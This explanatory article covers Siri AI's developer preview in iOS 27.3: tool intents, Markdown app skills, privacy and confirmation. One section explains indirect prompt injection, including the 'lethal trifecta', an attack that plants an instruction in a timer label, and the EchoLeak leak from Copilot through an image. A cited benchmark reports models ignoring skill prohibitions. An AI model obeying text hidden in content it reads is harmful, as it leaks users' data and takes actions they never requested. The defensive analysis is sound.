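| | MCP | Tool intents |
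|---|---|---|
| Which assistants can use the tools | Any assistant that supports the standard | Siri AI |
| Where the developer's code runs | In a separate program, on the person's computer or on a server | In the app or an extension of it |
| How a person gets the tools | By connecting the server to an assistant | By installing the app |
| How an input refers to content | Usually as text, a number or an identifier | Also as an entity that the app has defined |

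Apple's approach is easier for users. A coach with Elite Hoops on an iPhone doesn't need to know what a server is or connect anything. The approach also suits small developers whose apps keep their data on the device, since they don't have to run an online service for Siri AI to contact.

Entities may also save some steps. A typical MCP server for a basketball service would offer one tool for finding teams and another for adding players. The model would call the first to get the Tigers' identifier and pass it to the second. In App Intents, a team is an entity, so the system can help match "Tigers" to the right record before the action runs.

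A tool intent works only with Apple's assistant, which is a disadvantage for developers. A company can build one MCP server and offer it to people who use Claude, ChatGPT or a coding assistant. To reach Siri AI through the preview, it also has to describe its actions with App Intents, even if its MCP server already describes them. The same app intent can also appear in Shortcuts, so the extra work is useful beyond Siri AI.

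### How developers reacted

Most of the developers in Tsai's collection were pleased. Greg Pierce wrote that the change "sounds amazing," and Anders Borum was "extremely happy" with it. Morgan, whose app fit none of the domains and who therefore had the most to gain, called it a direction for Siri that "makes absolute sense." They were all responding within days to a feature they could not yet release to customers, so their comments are better evidence that Apple chose the right design than that the design works well.

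Apple said the preview was for "any developer." Rui Carmo, who saw no prospect of using Siri AI on iOS in the European Union, found that wording "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous."

Borum's request was more technical. An app intent often works well as both a Shortcuts action and a Siri AI tool, Borum wrote, but sometimes a developer wants a different one for each. People who build shortcuts tend to like small actions they can arrange themselves, such as one that gets a list of players and another that filters it by position. For Siri AI, a single action that finds players by any combination of details might be more dependable. And an input like the structured flight search, which Siri AI fills in by itself, could be tedious for a person to complete.

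Apple's opt-in already lets a developer offer an action in Shortcuts but not to Siri AI. Borum also wants a way to offer an action only to Siri AI. Without it, a developer who writes two versions of an action may have to show both in Shortcuts, where people would have to guess which of two similar entries to use.

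## App skills: written instructions for tasks with several steps

An app skill is a text file with advice for Siri AI on how to use an app's tools for a particular kind of request. The skill can't carry out actions itself, so it is useful only if the app also has tools that can, such as one that adds a product to a cart. According to Morgan, app intents still carry out the actions.

Siri AI can combine tools without a skill, as in Morgan's basketball example. Skills are for requests where the tools' descriptions don't make clear what to do. Apple's documentation, quoted by Viticci, suggests that a skill explain which app intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar actions or items apart, and what Siri should not do.

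The format comes from Anthropic, whose *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A new shop employee can work out how to use the cash register from the labels on its keys, but somebody has to explain what a regular customer means by "the usual."

### What the file contains

Each skill has its own folder, which holds a file called `SKILL.md` written in Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The skill's name and description are at the top, between two lines of hyphens, and the instructions follow in ordinary language. The developer keeps these folders in a skills bundle, which Xcode checks and compiles into the app, so people get the skills when they install the app.

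Apple's own example of a task for a skill is shopping. Siri AI searches for a product, adds it to the cart, chooses payment and delivery, and confirms the order. A skill for an imaginary pet-supply shop might look like this (the file is an illustration and not Apple's):

```
---
name: order-pet-supplies
description: Find and buy pet food and supplies, or repeat
  a past order, for delivery or pickup.
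---
If the person wants "the usual" or something they bought
before, use the find past orders tool. Otherwise, use the
search products tool.
```

If more than one size or flavor matches, ask which one.
If a food is out of stock, say so. Do not replace it with
another food, because a sudden change can upset an animal's
stomach.

Add the product to the cart, then use the get delivery
options tool. If the person gave a deadline, offer only
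options that meet it. Use the saved card and address unless
the person names others.

Before using the place order tool, state the product, size,
total price and delivery date, and ask the person to confirm.

"Cancel" usually means emptying the cart. Use the cancel
order tool only for an order that the person has placed.
```

The file refers to tools in plain English, as Apple's engineers recommended at the November question session. According to Gubarenko, they suggested writing "get car tool," for example, instead of the action's name in the app's source code. They also said that a skill's instructions should match the wording of the tools' names and descriptions. If the skill uses "basket" and the tools all use "cart," the model will probably still work correctly, but using the same word removes the ambiguity.

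A capable model has already learned roughly how online shopping works, so the most valuable lines in the file describe this particular shop. The file needs to state that the shop's customers say "cancel" when they want to empty the cart, because the model can't infer that. Without instructions, the model might also wrongly treat a similar food as a helpful substitute, as a similar brand of paper towels would be.

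### From a request to an order

Suppose the shop's app is on the screen and someone says, "Get Biscuit's usual food again. I need it by Friday." Viticci found four elements in the iOS 27.3 beta firmware that show how the planner deals with skills:

| Element | What it does | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| `available_skills` | Lists the names and descriptions of the skills Siri AI can choose from | The list includes `order-pet-supplies` and perhaps another skill for booking a grooming appointment |
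| `view_skill` | Loads the instructions of one skill | The planner opens `order-pet-supplies` |
| `activated_skill_instructions` | Holds the loaded instructions for the current turn of the conversation | The planner can refer to the shop's advice while it chooses tools |
| `get_skill_response` | Receives the skill's result or a follow-up question | Siri AI gets a question for the person or the details of the finished order |

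Once the planner has the instructions, it calls the tool for past orders. The app might return two recent orders of the same food, one for a small bag and one for a large. The skill includes an instruction to ask in this situation, so Siri AI asks which size the person wants.

If the person says "the big one," the planner adds it to the cart and looks up delivery options. Standard delivery is free but arrives on Saturday, so Siri AI offers only the faster service, which arrives on Thursday. It then states the price and date, and places the order if the person agrees.

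Viticci's descriptions come from the code of an early beta, so Apple may change how this works before spring. The phrase "for the current turn" suggests Siri AI doesn't keep the full text of every skill throughout a long conversation. In that case, it may have to reload the shop's skill when the person answers the question about size.

The planner chooses a skill by its name and description alone, before reading the rest. Those few lines matter most, because the pet shop's advice about substitutes has no effect if the planner overlooks the skill. "Manages the checkout flow" would describe that skill accurately, but the planner might not match it to a request for dog food.

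### Why Siri AI doesn't read every skill at once

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about four characters in English. The window has to hold any skills, along with the person's request, the earlier conversation, the descriptions of the available tools and the tools' results.

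In a summary of a June question session, Apple (2026) says the Private Cloud Compute model it offers developers has a context window of about 32,000 tokens. Apple hasn't published the figure for Siri AI's planner, but the developer model's limit illustrates the problem. The *Agent Skills Specification*, a guide to the format, recommends keeping a skill's instructions under 5,000 tokens. Six skills with instructions of that length would nearly fill a 32,000-token window before the user made a request. Their names and descriptions alone would take up around 1,600 tokens at most, because the format limits a name to 64 characters and a description to 1,024.

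Progressive disclosure means loading details only when they are needed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, measured its effects at the business software company Workday. They hid a random code in each skill's instructions and asked three small language models to return the code from the skill that fitted a task. A model could answer correctly only if the right skill's full text was in its context window, which held 32,000 tokens.

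With five skills, the models always succeeded, whether they had all the text from the start or loaded one skill at a time. With 50 skills, the largest of the three models found the right code 13 percent of the time when it had all the text and 72 percent of the time when it loaded skills as needed. Loading skills as needed also used 82 percent fewer tokens. With 100 skills, the full text no longer fitted in the context window, and every attempt to load it all failed.

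Selective loading requires an extra call to the model, which raised the average time from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds in one comparison. One model also did worse with selective loading at 20 skills, finding the right code in 38 percent of attempts instead of 68 percent. The models in the study were much smaller than the ones Siri AI probably uses in the cloud, and larger models may be less easily confused by irrelevant text. Still, a phone with dozens of apps could easily contain 100 skills, and loading all of them for every request would be wasteful even if it didn't confuse the model.

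### What a skill can't guarantee

Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill, according to notes that Gubarenko and Voorhees each took at Apple's sessions. The pet-food order needs about five, but a long shopping list could exceed the limit. If the planner searched for 20 products one at a time and added each to the cart separately, it would need 40 calls before payment. With batch actions, it could do the same work in two. Neither set of notes covers what happens to a task that reaches the limit before it is finished.

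A skill can't enforce the order of its steps either, because no separate software checks that the model has followed the instructions. Research on other assistants suggests this matters in practice. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill. The models saw only the skill's name and description at first, as in Siri AI, and had to open the file themselves. The researchers then checked the record of each attempt to see whether the model had followed the instructions.

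OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Claude Code, got the best overall score. It opened the right skill in 97 percent of its attempts, but in those attempts it met only about 63 percent of the skill's requirements, weighted by importance. It respected about 72 percent of the prohibitions. Some other models often failed to open the skill. Three of them opened it in only about a third of attempts in Claude Code, but in 65 to 71 percent in Codex.

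These figures can't be used as an estimate for Siri AI. The researchers chose requirements that a model would not meet by common sense, and tasks with tempting shortcuts, so ordinary skills should be easier to follow. Newer models have also come out since. But the difference between Claude Code and Codex shows how much results depend on the software around the model, and the test didn't include Siri AI's planner. A skill that works well in Claude Code may therefore not work as well in Siri AI.

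A skill also does not stop Siri AI from calling a tool directly. If someone says "place my order," the planner might call the place order tool without opening the skill, and so never read the line about stating the price. The developer of the pet shop's app therefore can't rely on that line to prevent unwanted purchases. The tool itself has to require confirmation, and the app's code has to reject an order if the cart is empty or the price has changed.

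Skills are a sensible place for advice that improves the result but that Siri AI could ignore without doing much harm. For example, if Siri AI doesn't hide the Saturday delivery option, the person will notice the date and choose the other one. A price check is less suitable for a skill, because the person may pay too much if Siri AI skips it.

### When a skill helps and when it hides a bad tool

Apple's engineers recommended skills for knowledge of a particular field and for sequences that can vary, but not as a replacement for well-designed tools. The pet shop's skill serves both purposes. It explains what customers mean and describes a purchase that may start with a search or a past order.

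Suppose the app had a single tool called "update cart," with a "mode" input that accepts the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The developer could write a skill explaining that 1 adds a product, 2 removes it and 3 empties the cart. This would probably work whenever Siri AI opened the skill. But if someone said only "take the cat litter out of my cart," Siri AI might use the tool without opening the skill, and the model would have to choose a number without that explanation. Three tools with clear names would solve the problem for every request, and the developer could delete the explanation from the skill.

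In some systems, a skill has to explain how the tools work. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, had agents operate services by typing commands. The skill files listed the correct commands, and agents without these files made over a thousand errors by inventing their own. Siri AI should need less of this help, because App Intents already gives it each tool's name and accepted inputs. If a Siri skill reads like a technical manual, the developer has probably put information in it that belongs in the tools.

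Anthropic advises developers to run an agent on typical tasks first, see where it struggles, and then write a skill for those problems. For Siri AI, that would mean first testing the tools without a skill. If simple requests fail, such as adding one product to the cart, the developer should improve the tools. If simple requests work but Siri AI picks the wrong past order or offers deliveries that arrive too late, a skill is more likely to help.

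The evidence so far is discouraging for having an AI model write the skill. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) summarizes a benchmark in which skills curated by people improved agents' performance, while skills written by models did not. One plausible reason is that a model mostly writes down what it would have done anyway. It could write a sensible page about online shopping, but someone at the pet shop would still have to explain what customers mean by "cancel."

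Anthropic recommends that developers work through a task with Claude, then ask it to record what succeeded and which mistakes it made. This at least gives the model information it didn't have beforehand. The developer of a Siri skill could do something similar with the records of failed tests.

### Apple's format and the open standard

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills for its Claude models in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Other products, including OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor, adopted the format before Apple did. Viticci writes that Apple is "fully supporting" the specification.

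Only five months earlier, Apple had argued for fixed schemas instead. The developer who asked in June why Siri AI relied on them had suggested skills written in Markdown as a more flexible alternative. According to Apple's summary of the session, it replied that schemas were a deliberate choice for consistency and privacy, and that an open system of skills would make it harder to ensure predictable and safe behavior. That concern still applies to the November preview, since skills can't guarantee what Siri AI does. Apple seems to have decided the extra flexibility was worth some loss of predictability.

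Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified." Besides the name and description, it allows four optional fields: a license, compatibility notes, other metadata and a list of tools that the agent may use without asking again. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, points out that any further fields are specific to one product.

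A standard skill can also include several files. Anthropic's skill for PDFs keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file, which Claude opens only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also contains a small program that extracts a form's fields, because ordinary code does this more reliably than a language model.

It's not clear that Siri AI will run programs included in a skill. Morgan and Voorhees describe app skills only as written instructions, and none of the four elements Viticci found is for running code. Most apps wouldn't need this, since a developer can put the same code in a tool intent. But a Claude Code skill that depends on a script may need some rewriting before it works in an iPhone app.

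Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can lead an agent to leak data or take unwanted actions, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and reading them first. Developers can do this with skills they download for a coding assistant, but someone who installs a shopping app from the App Store will probably never see its skills. A dishonest shop could write one that steers people toward its most expensive products. Apple will presumably have to examine the text of skills when it reviews apps, although misleading text can be hard to detect automatically.

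A skill might be useful beyond Siri because the format is shared. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whose reaction Tsai collected, wrote that Apple had implemented "exactly what I was looking for" and that an app's Markdown files could guide "any agent like Claude or Codex" as well as Siri.

This is probably true of the text, but another agent would also need a way to carry out the instructions. Apple said in June that apps can't call each other's app intents directly. Requests have to go through the system, which Apple says is for privacy and safety. If Claude read the pet shop's skill on a Mac, it would find the instruction to look up past orders first, but it couldn't call the iPhone or Mac app's tool for doing so.

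If a company also runs an MCP server with tools for the same actions and similar names, it could give Claude or Codex nearly the same skill that it ships in its app. The engineers advise referring to tools in plain English, which makes this easier because "the find past orders tool" can mean an app intent in Siri AI and an MCP tool in Claude. The developer would still need two sets of tools, but could write most of the instructions for using them once.

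## How Siri AI chooses an app, handles data and asks for consent

Siri AI must work out which app a request concerns before it can use that app's tools and skills. It may then need to get something from a second app, send data to Apple's servers and ask the person to confirm. Apple's example of sending favorite sneakers to a partner can involve all of these steps, because the person names the messaging app but not the app that has the sneakers.

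### Sending the sneakers

Suppose the sneakers are in a shoe shop's app and the messaging app is UnicornChat, Apple's sample app. Siri AI first has to find the sneakers. For this to work, the shop's developer must have described each shoe as an entity and put it in the semantic index, along with the fact that the person marked it as a favorite. Siri AI can then search the index without opening the shop's app. This step depends on the November change, because none of Apple's schemas describes shoes.

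If the person has three favorite pairs, Siri AI should ask which one to send. Developers can give each entity a title, subtitle and image, which Siri can show when it asks someone to choose between similar items. If the shop titles all three pairs "Running shoe" and omits the images, the person will struggle to answer.

Siri AI also has to identify the partner. According to the documentation Viticci quotes, it does this through Contacts, where people can record that someone is their partner. But UnicornChat has its own contact list, so an entry in Apple's app isn't enough to address the message. In Apple's June session on schemas, Niemeyer shows how to connect the two lists. The system passes UnicornChat a standard description of the person, and UnicornChat looks for a match in its own contacts.

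An app can also create a new record from a description it receives, which Niemeyer recommends when the content doesn't exist in the app yet. For a message, matching an existing contact is safer, because a newly created contact may not have a UnicornChat account.

Siri AI then has to move information about the sneakers from the shop's app to UnicornChat, a step Apple calls content transfer. The shop's developer chooses the forms this information can take, such as a web link or a picture. If the developer hasn't set up anything better, Siri AI may be able to send the partner only the product's name, which is much less useful than a link to the exact model and color.

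Finally, UnicornChat sends the message, drafting it first if the person has to approve the text. The full app doesn't have to open, because the code can run in an extension, a part of the app that the system can start separately. According to Gubarenko's notes, Apple engineers said that extensions generally start faster than full apps but didn't guarantee any particular speed.

### When an app's tools are available

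Siri AI doesn't consider every custom tool on the phone for every request. A tool intent is available only in certain contexts, and the engineers gave four examples:

- The person names the app.
- The app is on the screen.
- The app has a Live Activity running. This is a display, on the Lock Screen and elsewhere, that follows something in progress, such as a delivery.
- A search has returned one of the app's entities.

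In the sneakers request, the person names UnicornChat, and Siri AI chooses the shop's app because the search returns one of the shop's shoes. If the shop hadn't indexed its shoes, the person would have to name the shop's app or open it before asking.

Tsai quotes an example from Benjamin Mayo of the news site 9to5Mac. Someone waiting for a car can say "change the ride address" without naming the ride-sharing app, because Siri identifies the app from the Live Activity that is tracking the trip.

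This is an easy case because only one app is tracking a ride. If a food delivery is also on its way and the person says only "change the address," both apps' tools are available, and Siri AI should ask which address to change. The Live Activity ends after the trip, so the person will probably have to open the ride app or name it. Siri AI can also pick the right app but the wrong tool, for example by changing the pickup point instead of the destination.

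The choice is harder when two shopping apps could handle a request. Suppose someone at the Home Screen says, "Order more coffee filters," without naming an app, and neither app is open or has a delivery in progress. If both apps rely on tool intents, Siri AI can't use either unless a search finds something. If only one app has indexed a past order of coffee filters, Siri AI might find that order and use that app. If both have, it should ask which to use.

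A person's habits may not determine which app Siri chooses. With schemas, donations help Siri favor the app that someone usually uses, but the engineers said that tool intents are different and depend on context. They also described no setting for choosing a default, so people apparently can't pick a default app for shopping as they can for web browsing.

This approach is less convenient than an assistant that always picks a shop, but it makes sense for purchases because Siri AI is less likely to order from an app the person has forgotten they installed. It also gives developers a strong reason to index their content, since a search result can lead Siri AI to an app the person hasn't named.

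Developers can give Siri more context by attaching entities to notifications, alarms and the music that's playing. According to Apple, someone who hears a UnicornChat notification on their AirPods can then reply without naming the sender. Someone listening to a song in CosmoTunes, the sample music app, can say, "Play the live version."

### What leaves the device

The semantic index is on the device, but requests that use tool intents go through Private Cloud Compute, as Voorhees also heard at Apple's sessions. According to Gubarenko, the device sends information about the tools and their parameters. If a coach asked Siri AI to add Maya to the Tigers, the servers would need the request, the descriptions of Elite Hoops' tools and Maya's details. The planner also needs the results of earlier steps, so a list of matching teams probably goes to the servers too.

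Tool intents don't work offline in the preview, so a coach in a gym with no signal can't add Maya by asking Siri AI, even if Elite Hoops keeps its teams on the phone and works normally when used by hand. Siri can still do some other tasks without a connection.

In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a statement from June 2026, the company lists five requirements for these servers:

| Requirement | What it means for a request |
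|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical measures enforce the protections, so they don't depend on staff following a policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way to look at the data while the server is running |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one person's requests |
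| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check the software that the servers run |

At Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session during the June conference, engineers said that a server wipes its storage every time it restarts.

Apple's most capable model runs in Google's data centers, so Apple now has to meet these requirements there. Before an Apple device trusts a server, it checks cryptographic proof of the software the server is running and rejects anything Apple hasn't approved. On Google's servers, any component that could leak data if compromised needs proof from at least two independent suppliers, so an attacker who compromised only one supplier's proof should be unable to pass the check. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine.

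Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's engineers said anyone can download the server software and run it in a virtual machine on their own Mac. In June, Apple promised to publish the software for the servers at Google and to give researchers access to live machines there in a special research mode. It also said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer, with an updated security guide later in the year.

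Inspecting the software shows how it treats a request, but doesn't by itself show users where their request went. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether users could find this out and whether companies could keep their data in a particular region. The location of data could matter to a hospital or a bank even if every protection works as Apple describes.

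Private Cloud Compute covers only Apple's part of the process. When Siri AI places an order, the shop handles it under its own privacy policy, as it would if the person had ordered directly. Apple's engineers also warned that their guarantees don't apply if an app sends data to another company's AI model.

### Confirmation and the lock screen

Once Siri AI has chosen an action and filled in its inputs, it may ask the person to confirm. *Secure your app*, another session from Apple's June conference, explains that this decision depends on what the action could do, such as delete something or send data elsewhere, and on the current state of the system. Siri asks if the risk seems high, and the app's code never runs if the person says no.

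Apple attaches risk data to its schemas, and an action that adopts a schema inherits that data. A developer who uses the schema for deleting photos doesn't have to tell the system separately that the action is destructive.

Siri also takes into account whether an action affects other people. In Apple's sample calendar app, it may change a personal event without asking but ask before changing a lunch with several attendees. Siri treats content as private by default, so developers have to mark the entities that people have shared or made public and keep that information up to date. Otherwise, Siri might change a shared event without asking.

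It is less clear how the system assesses the risk of a tool intent. Apple's engineers said that every intent has risk data, but they explained only how schemas supply it. They said this five months before tool intents arrived. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, another forum thread from June, a developer asked whether an intent could declare its own level of risk.

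Until Apple makes this clearer, a developer with a "place order" tool shouldn't rely on Siri AI to detect that an order costs money, and should require confirmation in the tool's own code. The app can show a custom view when it asks for confirmation. In one of Apple's examples, this view lets the person adjust a food order before it goes to the restaurant.

Too many confirmations can make people less safe, because they start to approve requests without reading them. The wording also matters, particularly on AirPods, where people have no screen to check. "Shall I place the order?" leaves out the price, which is probably what they most need to hear.

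Siri also works on the lock screen, so a thief could try to use it on a stolen phone. Each schema has a default rule about whether the person must unlock the device first, and developers can make that rule stricter but not weaker. For custom actions, developers can set the rule themselves. If a delivery app's developer forgets to set one for canceling orders, a stranger might be able to cancel an order without the passcode.

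People have some control over how Siri uses their apps. When testers asked about their electric cars in July, Siri asked for permission before using the car's app. For years, iOS has also had settings to turn off Siri on the lock screen and stop it from learning how someone uses a particular app. It is unclear whether people will be able to control individual tool intents, for example by letting a shop's app search for products but not place orders.

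### Instructions hidden in content

When Siri AI reads a message or a web page, the text goes to the same model that handles the person's request, and language models can't reliably tell the two apart. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker only has to put text where the assistant will read it, and doesn't need access to the phone.

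Apple's engineers describe two ways an attacker can misdirect the model. The model may choose the right action but use the attacker's details, so a message meant for someone's mother goes to the attacker. It may also choose a different action. In their example, a person asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a web page that passes the email's contents to the attacker.

The engineers refer to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta," three conditions that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. They broaden the last condition to cover any action with side effects. Even the harmless sneakers request could meet all three conditions, because Siri AI uses the person's contacts, may read a product description written by an unknown seller, and can send a message.

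This problem is older than Siri AI. When Apple delayed its personalized Siri in March 2025, Willison guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security might be the reason, because the planned features were "the worst possible combination" for such attacks.

Private Cloud Compute doesn't prevent prompt injection either. It is designed to stop outsiders from reading a request, but a malicious email can be part of the request's legitimate content, and the model may follow the email's instructions even when the data stays private.

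Some of Apple's safeguards are fixed rules that the model can't override, such as requiring the person to confirm an action or unlock the phone. Others only make an attack less likely to succeed. For example, Apple labels untrusted text so that the model treats it more cautiously, a technique called spotlighting (unrelated to Spotlight search). An attacker may be able to write text that the model follows despite the label, so the engineers recommend fixed rules as the baseline. They call the problem an "active research area" and talk about reducing the risk rather than removing it.

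Deciding which actions need a fixed rule can be hard, because even setting a timer can be risky. A hidden instruction could make the model write another instruction in the timer's label. When the person later asks for a list of timers, the model reads the label and may act on it. Apple therefore doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation, and lets the system decide case by case whether to ask.

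The rules about context may also provide some protection, although the engineers presented them as a way to reduce ambiguity. If an email contains an instruction to move money, a banking app's custom tools shouldn't be available to Siri AI unless something has brought that app into the request. The protection would be weaker if a search returned content from many apps, or if Siri AI treated an app's name in the email as if the user had named the app.

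Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, an attack on a comparable assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that researchers at Aim Security discovered in 2025. Instructions in a single email could make Copilot leak data when the recipient later asked it about something unrelated. The recipient didn't have to click anything, because the data left through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

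EchoLeak is relevant to Apple's confirmations because a confirmation helps only if the software detects a risky action before taking it, and loading an image doesn't look like sending private data. Natalie Shapira, who studies AI agents at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the challenge is "the chain of permissions and actions" linking a model to many apps and services. Each app that opens its tools to Siri AI adds to that chain, and Apple has less control over custom tools than over its own schemas.

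RSAC Research reported that it could manipulate Apple's earlier on-device model in 76 of 100 tests, according to Fox News. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4, and AppleInsider reported no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. That model predates Siri AI, so the result can't be used to estimate how often an attack on the new assistant would work.

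## What Siri AI can do in Apple's own apps

Other companies can only test their integrations for now, but Apple is already adding the new abilities to its own apps. In the November announcement, which Viticci quotes, Apple wrote that it had "started rolling out these new capabilities" and named 15 apps.

Ten of them belong to categories that already had a domain for Siri AI: Calendar, Files, Finder, Mail, Maps, Messages, Music, Notes, Photos and Reminders. The other five are Journal, Preview, Safari, Shortcuts and Weather. None had a domain of its own that worked with Siri AI, so Apple probably had the same problem with them as Jordan Morgan had with Elite Hoops. Apple may have solved it the same way, with custom actions, or it could be using unpublished schemas.

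### Coffee shops, old files and browser tabs

Apple's two examples of new requests were finding a coffee shop the user visited last week and archiving files that haven't been opened in over a year.

In the first, the person doesn't know the shop's name, so Siri AI has to turn "last week" into dates and search a record of where the person has been. The most likely source is the list of visited places that Maps can keep, but a photo or calendar entry could also show where they were. If Siri AI finds the wrong shop, the person can ask again.

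Archiving files is harder because it changes how they are stored. Siri AI has to check when each file was last opened, rather than last edited. It also has to decide what "archive" means, since some people would want the files compressed and others would want them moved to a separate folder. A file that nobody has opened for a year may still be important. Someone may not look at a lease until they need it, and then expect to find it where they left it. It would help if Siri AI showed the list of files before archiving them.

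The best-documented additions are in Safari. Users will be able to ask Siri to organize their tabs and to clear the history of a single website, according to Slashdot's *iOS 27.3 Adds Vertical Tabs, Adaptive Dark Mode to Safari* (2026), which summarizes a MacRumors article. Another Siri feature for the browser will follow.

Before this update, Safari already had a setting that groups open tabs by topic, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*. It can keep pages about a new couch apart from pages about a weekend trip, for example. Now a person can ask Siri AI to group them. Someone who has been looking at engagement rings on a shared iPad can also ask it to clear that one site's history, instead of searching the history and deleting the entries by hand.

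*iOS 27.3 und Co* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) lists two more additions in the third public beta, which Apple released on 1 December. Siri AI can use Safari web pages as context and answer users' questions about their own health data. Health isn't among the 15 apps on Apple's list, so the list is incomplete.

Safari is also a good test of the safeguards against hidden instructions, because Siri AI can now read a web page and delete browsing history in the same app. If Siri AI asked for confirmation before deleting, users could also catch ordinary misunderstandings, such as Siri AI being about to clear the whole history instead of one site's.

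### What testers have seen work

The most direct evidence comes from Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg. *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden* (Rechsteiner, 2026) cites Gurman's 8 November newsletter, according to which people using the developer beta can ask Siri AI which tasks it can do in Apple's apps and then have it do them.

That list of tasks is useful because an app's menus and buttons show what it can do, while a person speaking to Siri has to guess. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) quotes Viticci's complaint that during Siri AI's first two months it was "always a bit unclear what would work and what would break" inside apps. A list helps users know what would work, as long as Siri AI can reliably do the tasks on it. Rechsteiner doesn't name the tasks Gurman saw or say how often they succeeded.

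Mehrotra (2026), in *Safari’s biggest tab-management upgrade in years could finally end your browser clutter*, and MobileSyrup's *Safari gets Siri AI actions and Vertical Tabs with macOS 27.3* (2026) reported the Safari commands on 3 November, the day the first beta came out. Reports written that quickly are good evidence that Apple has included a feature but weak evidence that it works well. The coffee shop and old files examples still come only from Apple's descriptions.

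Accounts of the original Siri AI are more detailed because people had months to test it, but they aren't tests of 27.3. In June, MacSparky's *The New Siri Doesn't Suck* described a useful answer about the weather that took the calendar into account and another that drew on a note, though some other requests stalled. In July, a hands-on MacStories article found that Siri AI could often handle several requests at once, such as setting multiple timers with one command. Siri AI could therefore already combine information from Apple's apps and do several simple things in a row. The 27.3 update gives it more actions to choose from and, through skills, advice on using them.

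### Apple's own skills

Viticci found that the first beta of iOS 27.3 includes three skills written by Apple. One gives instructions for selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci mentions file management skills in the plural, so the other two may both deal with files.

Even a simple edit to a note may need written instructions. Suppose a note about a holiday contains a packing list, a paragraph about flights and a hotel address, and someone says, "Make the part about the flights shorter." Siri AI has to find where that part begins and ends, write a shorter version and replace only the original paragraph. Replacing the whole note would delete the packing list, and adding the new version at the end would leave both versions in the note. Each of these actions is a reasonable use of some editing tool, so a description of the tools alone might not prevent the mistake. A skill can tell Siri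 AI to select the right text first and leave the rest alone.

The file-management skills are more unusual because they explain Siri AI's tools by comparing them to bash commands. Bash is a shell, a program in which people control a computer by typing commands instead of clicking. The comparisons might work like this (the pairings are illustrative and not taken from Apple's skills):

| Bash command | What it does | Similar tool for Siri AI |
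|---|---|---|
| `find` | Lists files that meet a condition, such as not having been opened for a year | Search for files |
| `mkdir` | Creates a folder | Create a folder |
| `mv` | Moves or renames files | Move files |

Siri AI doesn't run these commands. Its tools are still app intents, and the commands only help the model understand them.

The likely reason is that language models are already very good at using bash. Programmers have published bash scripts, manuals and answers to questions for decades, and much of that text ends up in training data. Apple's file tools are new, so a model's training data contains few or no examples of their use. Once the model learns that a tool is like `find`, it can apply its training on bash, including how people combine commands. For example, people typically archive old files in bash by listing them with `find`, making a folder with `mkdir` and moving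 them there with `mv`, and the same steps work with Siri AI's tools.

A comparison like this can also mislead the model where the two things differ. The bash command `rm` deletes a file immediately, but Finder normally moves deleted files to the Trash, where people can recover them. By default, `mv` can also replace an existing file of the same name without a confirmation prompt. A skill that uses these comparisons should state any differences that could cause someone to lose a file.

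Apple's engineers have told developers not to use skills as a replacement for well-designed tools, and using a skill to explain what a tool does comes close to that. Perhaps Apple found that even clear tool descriptions weren't enough for long file tasks. Other developers could make similar comparisons if their apps resemble software that models already handle well. For example, the maker of a database app could compare its search tool to a query in SQL, a common database language. Elite Hoops has no obvious equivalent, because there is no widely used command for adding a player to a basketball team.

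### The reports about spring 2027

Siri can already handle some tasks for people using the developer beta, according to the summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (8 November 2026). The article's title seems to contradict Apple's statement that the rollout had begun, but a second headline reads "Siri AI can already control your apps, Apple wants it to do more."

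Gurman's newsletter, published the same day, helps to explain the confusion. In Rechsteiner's account, it covers three plans with different dates:

- The wider abilities in Apple's own apps could reach everyone in December 2026.
- Support for other companies' apps should follow in spring 2027, still as a preview.
- Apple wants to make Siri "more like an agent," possibly in 2027, but hasn't settled what that would involve and might drop the idea.

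The first AppleInsider headline appears to combine the subject of the first plan with the date of the second, in which case the two don't conflict. Apple began the rollout to testers on 3 November, most people should get the features in Apple's apps in December, and support for other apps won't arrive until spring.

Other reports support the December date. Six Colors' *Safari update brings vertical tabs, adaptive dark mode, AI integration* (2026) gave the same date on the day of the announcement. Apple released the third developer betas on 30 November, according to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026), and the public betas a day later. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) describes the software as close to its final form, and Schwarzenbach expects the release in mid-December. The extra Safari feature is due after December,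 so Apple's apps may well gain further abilities in spring too.

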